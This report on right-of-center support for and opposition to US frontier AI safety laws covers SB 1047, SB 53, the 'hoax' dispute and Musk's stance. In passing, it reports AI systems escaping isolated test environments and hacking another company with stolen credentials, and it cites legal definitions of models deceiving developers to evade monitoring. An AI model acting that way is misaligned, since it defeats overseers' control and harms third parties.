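# Conservative and Republican Support for Frontier AI Safety Regulation in the United States

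## Frontier AI rules and how they became a party question

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that place duties on the companies building the most capable AI systems, to prevent mass deaths or damage on a very large scale. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026, but California, New York and Illinois had, each under a Democratic governor. Critics of these laws often treat AI safety as a project of Democrats and their allies. Yet members of Congress, state legislators, religious conservatives and policy writers on the right have called for legal safeguards against the same dangers. How much this counts against the critics' claim depends on exactly what those conservatives support.

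A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly relied on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually setting the threshold at 10^26. This approach dates to an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

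Catastrophic risk also has a legal meaning, though each law sets its own threshold. California's current statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers three kinds of incident. The model could give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user, which is known as loss of control. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information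 that is publicly available elsewhere. Much of the public argument over AI, including jobs, teenagers' use of chatbots, deepfakes and data centers, concerns things outside this definition.

The duties are now fairly standard. A company writes a safety plan that sets out the dangerous abilities it will look for, the test results that would cause concern, and how it would respond. It tests its models, publishes the plan without trade secrets, and reports serious incidents to the state within a deadline. Some bills also require an outside firm to audit whether the company has complied. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all of them included a safety plan, its publication, and the assessment and mitigation of risk. It found no agreement on compulsory outside evaluation.

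### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with expensively modified versions of them. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity.

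Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and build the means to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, though not copies held by others. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

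Violations that caused death, injury or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a rule aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that it might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation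 Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections, which the veto message does not mention.

At that stage the dispute did not closely follow party lines. The bill's four sponsors were all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), but so was the governor who vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, criticized the bill as a threat to innovation, while Elon Musk endorsed it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

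Wiener followed with a narrower bill, SB 53. After the veto, Newsom had commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. SB 53's opening findings endorse the report's principles. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the $100 million one. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety plan, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their own models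 internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers also may not retaliate against safety staff who report a danger. Penalties for large developers are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them.

The main change between the two bills is that SB 53 gives the state much less control over what companies do. It contains no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Legislators added a clause on outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. The law mainly requires companies to publish a plan and follow it, so as written, a company that follows even a modest plan has met most of its requirements.

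The incident clause is narrow as well. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only on some other ground. One such ground is that the model, outside any test meant to provoke deception, deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raised the catastrophic risk.

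SB 53 also has no force where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. California may let companies meet an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. Wiener has recommended SB 53 as a national standard.

New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois law had support from both parties and is the first to require yearly outside audits, which start in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. It is a partial exception to the pattern CSIS describes, in which the strictest proposals fail and those closest to existing company practice become law.

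### From Biden's order to the 2026 midterms

In 2023, frontier AI regulation was not clearly associated with either party. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking for powerful models to be licensed. Over the next three years, the parties took sides on the issue.

- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order that instructs AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release.
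- January 2025: Donald Trump revokes the order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signs one that in effect ends the testing requirements, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.
- Spring 2026: Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives only about 50 companies access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House discusses a formal government review of such models before release, and in June settles for a voluntary scheme.
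- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that an AI system it was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems.
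- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Between the second and third of these dates, the Trump administration did much to associate the word "safety" with Democrats. In 2025 it renamed the federal AI Safety Institute, which had evaluated models under Biden, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that summer, Trump signed an order in December creating a task force to challenge such laws in court.

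Mythos unsettled this, though how much is debatable. The Platformer column, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes something close to a conversion, with officials who had sneered at safety now in a mild panic. CSIS sees less change, describing the deregulatory posture as "still firm, but has its limits". The June order fits the CSIS reading better because it imposed no legal duties. So does the agreement on responsible development that the White House later arranged with the major AI companies, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding.

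In California, by contrast, Democratic Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. According to NPR, the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

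Two days later Newsom's office published a set of recommendations, summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's life. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had included both compulsory outside checks and a shutdown capability.

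The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Their presentation was openly partisan. In the press release, Newsom accuses Trump of shrugging his shoulders and leaving regulation to the companies, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that he is widely expected to run for president. It was easier to portray frontier safety as a Democratic cause at the end of 2026 than in 2024.

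### The strands of the right

Republicans disagree about AI along older divisions within the party. Free-market and technology-industry conservatives think new rules would slow growth and, often, that they would favor incumbents. Economists call the second worry regulatory capture. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot, so it may welcome a rule that burdens both. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". This wing of the party has largely set the administration's policy. It does not oppose all legislation, since the White House wants a light federal statute, chiefly one that would preempt state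 laws.

National-security Republicans worry mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and rivalry with China, and Mythos was the kind of model that concerns them. These worries can lead them to support frontier safety rules, but can just as easily lead them to support export controls on advanced chips, which restrict Chinese buyers without limiting what American developers train.

The populist right distrusts large companies and elites and will use government against them, and is therefore the part of the right least averse to regulation. Its complaints about AI tend to concern jobs, children, data centers and the power of technology companies, so even a fierce populist critic of the industry may have no position on catastrophic risk. Religious conservatives overlap with the populists but base their arguments on the nature of the human person. Many object to machines that pose as friends or lovers,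 and some object to the ambition to build a mind greater than man's, which is much closer to the worry about losing control of AI.

Individuals straddle these lines. Vance gave the free-market speech in Paris, yet most observers count him among the populists.

"Right-of-center" loosely covers people who have held office as Republicans or served in a Republican administration, people who write for conservative or free-market institutions, and people who call themselves conservative. The label describes the speaker rather than the proposal, so a Republican who favors voluntary testing is right-of-center but has not endorsed frontier safety rules, which are legal duties.

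Some people are hard to classify as conservatives or Republicans. Libertarian writers on technology may share little with the right beyond suspicion of the state, and some investors and engineers joined Trump's coalition late, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Musk is the hardest to classify. He spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024 and worked in his administration in 2025, but he says he voted for Democrats for years before that, and he owns xAI, a company that frontier rules would apply to.

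## The charge that AI safety is a Democratic project

Most people who call AI safety a Democratic cause come from the free-market and technology wing of the right, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. David Sacks has made the case at greatest length. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, published a talk describing advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people must understand before they can live with it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

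That post mentioned neither party. The dispute became partisan days later, when Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and large donor to Democrats, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. He wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

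In November he argued that Americans distrust AI because a few billionaires have paid for a campaign of fear. He cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money", as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). The polling does not establish what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement and defends it, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

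By February 2026 Sacks was calling Anthropic "left-wing" and accusing it of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). On 1 March he posted that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended (reproduced by MRC Free Speech America, 2026, a conservative media-watchdog site). Two days earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company limited its military use, so part of the hostility came from a dispute that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Sacks has since left the White House and started a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

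The best-known super PAC on his side of the argument is Leading the Future, funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. When it launched in August 2025, its leaders warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and build a patchwork of regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, later spoke of "extreme ideological gatekeepers" in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliate Build American AI, complained to Semafor of "conflicting, ideologically driven rules" in the states. In *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, Leamer attacked Senator Bernie Sanders and described the movement for a moratorium on AI as a gift to China.

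The network's complaint is about ideology rather than party, partly for a practical reason: it supports candidates from both parties. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries by September 2026. Think Big also spent millions against Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's RAISE Act. This strategy makes sense only if Democrats are divided over AI.

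Trump has made the charge most bluntly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Trump responded two days later with six posts on Truth Social, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. In one he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX", no different from the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments, and blamed them all on the "foul play" of "Destructionists" and "Deviants" (post linked in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In another he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. In a third he gave a similar list of hoaxes and named the party: "These are all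 Radical Left Dumocrats, who never give up, but seldom win" (quoted in Raw Story, *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse*, 2026).

Trump offered no evidence for the link, and Musk, who backed him in 2024, was one of the people who had just called for a slowdown. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave a milder reading. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he told reporters that the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. On that reading, Trump was disputing a forecast that people in either party could believe.

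These statements combine at least three claims: that only Democrats support frontier safety rules, that the rules also serve other Democratic goals, and that Democrats fund and staff the AI safety movement. Each claim has to be judged on different evidence.

### Whether only Democrats support the rules

Trump's line about "Radical Left Dumocrats" comes closest to this claim. It covers every supporter, so a single clear exception refutes it. That exception must be a Republican who wants to place a legal duty on developers because of catastrophic risk. Objecting to data centers or to chatbots for teenagers is not enough.

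Several Republicans in Congress appear to support regulating frontier AI. In the week of Trump's posts, Solender reported, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill to create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that Congress could not wait much longer to address "frontier AI risks". Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined a Democrat on a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch". John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, is a weaker example, because his statement that "we must slow down development" does not commit him to any particular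 law.

Few of the more careful people who make this charge believe it in this form. MeriTalk reported that Sacks said proposals in Republican states had "a lighter touch" than those in Democratic ones, but added that "everyone just seems to be motivated by the imperative to do something on AI". Lydia Moynihan, a New York Post columnist who quoted Leamer in support, described the people trying to slow AI as a coalition of socialists, Hollywood unions, Chinese officials and "Jan. 6 organizers". The newsletter Nonzero reproduces the passage, whose last group organized the protest that preceded the 2021 attack on the Capitol and is not Democratic.

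A more defensible version of the charge is that Democrats support such rules more often and more forcefully. Testing it would require counting sponsors, roll-call votes and governors' signatures, and examining how each party's leaders use their power over the agenda. Some of that evidence supports the charge. Democratic governors signed all three state laws, and Johnson signaled in September that the House would take no action on AI before its pre-election recess. A handful of Republican sponsors does not disprove this version, because it claims only a difference of degree.

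The charge depends partly on what counts as AI regulation. A June 2026 opinion article on the website of the radio station WCBM warned that Democrats "aim to regulate their way to safety" and listed their proposals: public ownership of half of each AI company, taxes on technology firms, human control of military AI, limits on data centers, and rules on discrimination and lost jobs. None of these is a frontier safety rule, so while the list is decent evidence that Democrats want to regulate AI in many ways, it doesn't show who supports such rules.

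### Whether the rules carry Democratic aims

Sacks's main example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he said the law made it illegal for a model to have a "disparate impact" on a protected group, meaning results that harm one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. He argues that developers who are liable for unequal outcomes may have to build diversity policy into their systems, which would then shape the answers every user gets.

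MRC Free Speech America makes a similar complaint about speech, alleging that Biden's State Department and other agencies imposed "anti-free speech codes" on AI development, partly through more than $3 million in grants to combat misinformation and hate.

Sacks's argument is a serious objection to Colorado's law, but it extends to frontier rules only if they impose similar duties. A frontier bill that required developers to screen models for biased answers or false claims before release, or that let an agency add such requirements later, would support extending it. A statute whose duties cover only mass casualties, major cyberattacks and loss of control would count against extending it.

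California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. Sacks wrote of "Woke AI and other AI regulations", and the words "and other" group it with an anti-discrimination law.

The worry about later additions is better founded. SB 53 largely lets the company decide what goes in its safety plan, so officials have little room to add anything. A law that let the state write standards for models would give them more. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations call for baseline state standards, so Sacks's objection could be stronger against a bill based on them than it was against SB 53, depending on what the bill allowed those standards to cover.

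Criticism from groups further left is some evidence that the catastrophic-risk and progressive agendas on AI are separate. The AI Now Institute, which criticizes corporate power over AI, argues that talk of existential risk has often "eclipsed" the material harms that AI companies cause and has drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws against them. One would expect fewer such complaints from progressives if catastrophic-risk rules were a vehicle for their agenda.

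### Whether the money and staff are Democratic

The most durable form of the charge concerns the donors and staff behind AI safety. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher Sacks relies on, traces more than $1 billion in spending on AI's existential risks to a few donors tied to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The largest by far is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, his $135 million in political donations went entirely to Democrats. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) names two former Biden officials among Anthropic's leaders, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic aide.

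One widely repeated statistic from the Bull Moose Project is shaky because the project describes it in two different ways. In the report's summary, 99.8 percent is the Democratic share of more than $611 million in political giving by the whole donor network. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the project's president, Aiden Buzzetti, uses the same percentage for donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group.

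Even accurate totals like these show only the donors' general politics. Someone may give to Democrats because of abortion or taxes and fund AI research for unrelated reasons. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political operation in 2025, according to Pigman, so the same reasoning would make opposition to the rules a Republican project, a description Leading the Future would presumably reject.

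A list of Republican supporters refutes the claim that only Democrats support the rules, but it is little evidence against the claim that Democratic donors run the movement. Donors who want a law passed in a divided country have good reason to recruit Republicans, so the movement would likely have Republican members whether those donors run it or it has real support in both parties.

The Bull Moose Project reports that the effective altruist network has begun "replicating" SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, all of which had Republican governors. The same five states could be cited as evidence that frontier rules appeal to Republicans. In July 2026 Public First Action, a group that Anthropic helps to fund, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, as Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million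 conservative AI project* (2026). This could be seen as buying a front or as ordinary persuasion of the people whose votes the group needs. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published three days after the "hoax" posts, took the suspicious view of organizations that warn about AI.

Evidence about causes and timing would be better. The charge would be stronger if Republican advocates took up the issue only after receiving a grant, repeated their funders' proposals word for word, or stopped speaking about it when the money ran out. It would be weaker if Republicans held these views before anyone funded them, if others held them without any funding, or if they disagreed with their funders on an important question, such as whether federal law should override state law. Willingness to oppose Trump would also count against the charge, since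 a grant to an advocacy group does not make up for the harm that opposing him does to a Republican's standing in the party.

Some of this is hard to check because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may do political work without naming its donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of the money it passed to its super PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. The secrecy adds to suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Some people who make the charge also come close to treating every Republican supporter as another sign of the network's reach, which would make the charge impossible to disprove.

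Even if the claim about money were entirely true, it would not show whether the rules are good. Adelstein replied to Sacks that wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

### Whether the rules protect large AI companies

Sacks's first accusation, regulatory capture, is separate from the charge of partisanship, because a company can seek rules that hurt its rivals whichever party passes them. 404 Media observed that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks that Anthropic's warnings serve its own interests, though it thought Sacks and Musk were poorly placed to make the argument, given their own influence in Washington. Molly White, an independent technology critic, told NPR that the spending war between AI super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, carried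 by Michigan Public).

Conservatives often combine this charge with the charge that AI regulation serves incumbents. A Washington Examiner contributor called Anthropic the "chief advocate of Biden-style AI regulation" and, in the same passage, accused it of trying to protect its position as an incumbent. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups and funds Leading the Future, gave an account that connects the two charges. According to MRC Free Speech America, he said in 2024 that Biden officials had told technology leaders in private meetings that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" under government control. This account is his own recollection.

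Regulatory capture is easier to test than the claim about money, because one can look at who bears the costs. A licensing system, in which a company needs permission to build a powerful model, would give incumbents an advantage. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative anti-tax group, makes that case against an earlier proposal by Blumenthal in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, calling it a cartel. SB 53 fits the theory poorly because its heavier duties don't apply to smaller companies. Amodei said that Anthropic backed the bill only after it exempted all but the largest developers. A large company might still gain from the bill, because practices the company already follows can become a legal standard that a growing rival must later meet.

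Trump's version contradicts Sacks's. In the "hoax" post Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In Sacks's account they ask for it because they expect to profit. By September 2026 Sacks's answer to Anthropic and OpenAI was simpler. In Basu's summary, he says they can slow themselves down if they think the frontier is moving too fast. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so a rule has to bind them too. But a company seeking an advantage would also ask for a rule that binds its competitors, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive.

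## Elon Musk, from SB 1047 to 2026

Elon Musk is the most famous Trump supporter to have endorsed a frontier safety bill, and he owns an AI company that the bill would have regulated. His endorsement is evidence against the claim that only Democrats want such rules, and it could also be cited as evidence that AI companies use regulation against one another. His conduct since then complicates both arguments.

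### The endorsement of August 2024

On 26 August 2024, while SB 1047 was waiting for a vote in the full California Assembly, Musk wrote on X that this was "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but that "all things considered" California "should probably pass" the bill. The reason he gave was that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, just as governments regulate any product or technology that might endanger the public (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

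Musk gave no other argument. He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or discuss any of the bill's provisions, such as its shutdown requirement. He qualified his support with "probably," which the headline of Hetzner's article left out.

Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI had come out against it the week before, Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, and Meta had filed a list of concerns. Anthropic had won some amendments and told Newsom that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, also opposed the bill. Among the heads of large AI developers, Musk gave it the clearest support. He also stood to bear some of the cost, since he had founded xAI the year before and had just opened a very large computing cluster in Memphis.

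Musk had endorsed Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania, and he backed SB 1047 six weeks later. The Republican platform adopted that July promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which it said imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047, was meanwhile saying that his bill "builds on President Biden's executive order". Musk was therefore supporting a state bill that its author presented as an extension of an order Trump had promised to repeal.

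### Whether he spoke as a conservative

Musk feared AI before he supported Republicans. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he ‘hopes AI is nice to us’* (2026) traces his warnings to the early 2010s, when he invested in DeepMind, a London AI company, partly to watch its progress. He later compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to commercial laboratories. In 2017 he told a meeting of American governors that AI was a rare case in which government should regulate before harm occurs. This record covers about half of the "over 20 years" he claimed in his post.

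Before endorsing SB 1047, Musk joined more than 1,000 technology leaders in signing a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development (The Washington Times, 2024). The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk had given $10 million for safety research in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the letter. He has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 20 percent, and at other times at between 10 and 20 percent.

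For most of that period he was not a Republican. He has said he voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Joe Biden in 2020, and in 2017 he quit Trump's business advisory councils over the president's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. In May 2022 he announced that he would vote Republican, saying Democrats had become the party of division and hate.

In August 2024, Musk had only recently moved to the right. He had endorsed the Republican nominee but had never held office as a Republican. He joined the administration the following year, fell out with Trump over the federal budget, talked of starting a third party, and then returned to funding Republicans. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* in July 2026, he said he had become too involved in politics: "I got carried away, frankly." He can reasonably be counted as on the right since 2022, but he already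 held his view of AI before then, and he cited no conservative principle in the 2024 post.

### The Colorado lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general to block Senate Bill 24-205, the algorithmic-discrimination law that David Sacks uses as his main example of "woke" AI regulation. The law does not address mass casualties, so opposing it is compatible with supporting SB 1047.

xAI brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Its main complaint was about speech. *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law*, by Varghese, Baby and Stempel, reported that xAI argued the law would force it to alter its model, Grok, to reflect the state's views on diversity instead of being objective. Trump's Justice Department then moved to join the case, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection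 guarantee because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities but exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Late that month, xAI and Colorado's attorney general asked the court to pause the suit while legislators considered replacing the law, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026).

xAI also argued in court that a "patchwork" of state regulation can hamper innovation and deter competition. This is the standard argument against state frontier laws. It applies beyond discrimination rules to any state AI law, including SB 1047, which Musk had wanted California to pass. xAI's lawyers could respond that companies plead every argument available and that this one was secondary.

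### The testing order that Trump did not sign

The next episode did concern catastrophic risk. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos led officials from several departments to spend weeks negotiating an executive order on the most powerful models. The White House scheduled the signing for 21 May 2026 and invited technology executives.

Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The draft also provided for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats to banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. It explicitly stated that it created no mandatory licensing or approval requirement (The Straits Times, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Technology companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to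 14, but OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the voluntary system. The draft was not a frontier safety rule, because it imposed no legal duty, but it was much closer to one than anything else Trump's White House had prepared.

The administration was divided. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested some models, wanted to keep the lead on testing, which the intelligence agencies also wanted. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, criticized the idea on social media. That same week, more than 60 loyalists wrote to Trump urging him to go further and require government approval of powerful models before release.

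Trump called off the signing while some of the guests were still traveling. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one source explained the decision by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

The evidence that Sacks persuaded Trump is stronger than the evidence for anyone else. Politico reported that Sacks called Trump on the morning of 21 May, surprising officials who thought Sacks accepted the order. He reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

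Musk's role is less certain. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that he, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had persuaded the White House to drop the order, partly by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post also reported last-minute calls from the three men. Musk denied it on X: "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order". He added that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Meta also said Zuckerberg's call came after that decision.

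Axios put all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Trump was explaining his decision to reporters by Thursday morning, so a call in that period could have come before the decision or just after it. Semafor's account of wider lobbying is harder to reconcile with Musk's denial, because he is unlikely to have campaigned against an order whose contents he did not know. The sources are anonymous and Musk is an interested party, so this report can say only that he reportedly helped to stop the order and that he denies it.

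If Musk's denial is true, he had not learned what was in the most important federal proposal since Trump took office for testing frontier models, although he said he had advocated AI regulation for two decades. He does not support the proposal in either account. Trump signed a voluntary scheme in June.

### Peer review by rivals

In a July interview with The Economist, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that each give its competitors a week or two to inspect a new model before release. The government would act only if the reviewers found a problem and the maker was not dealing with it. He wanted this to begin "immediately" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). His plan built on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body that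 would test its members' models. Musk would also include Chinese laboratories, and reviewers would report risks to both Washington and Beijing.

He gave two reasons for using rivals. Competitors understand the technology and gain from finding faults in one another's products, so they "can keep each other honest". He also thought it "quite difficult" for an official without deep technical knowledge to judge whether a model should be released.

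The second point has some merit, since few people are skilled at evaluating models and the government has had trouble recruiting them. The plan's weakness is its incentives. Il Foglio (2026), an Italian newspaper, called the idea debatable because it leaves the first scrutiny to competitors. Companies that must submit to one another's review every few months might go easy on each other or exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's launch. The plan would also require companies to share unreleased models with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, share information about threats but not their unreleased models, and xAI was not a member.

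Musk's July plan is much weaker than SB 1047, which included a release ban, audits and penalties. The plan starts with no legal duties and ends with a government power to intervene that Musk left undefined. Its review of one or two weeks is also about the length that companies had wanted in the May order instead of 90 days.

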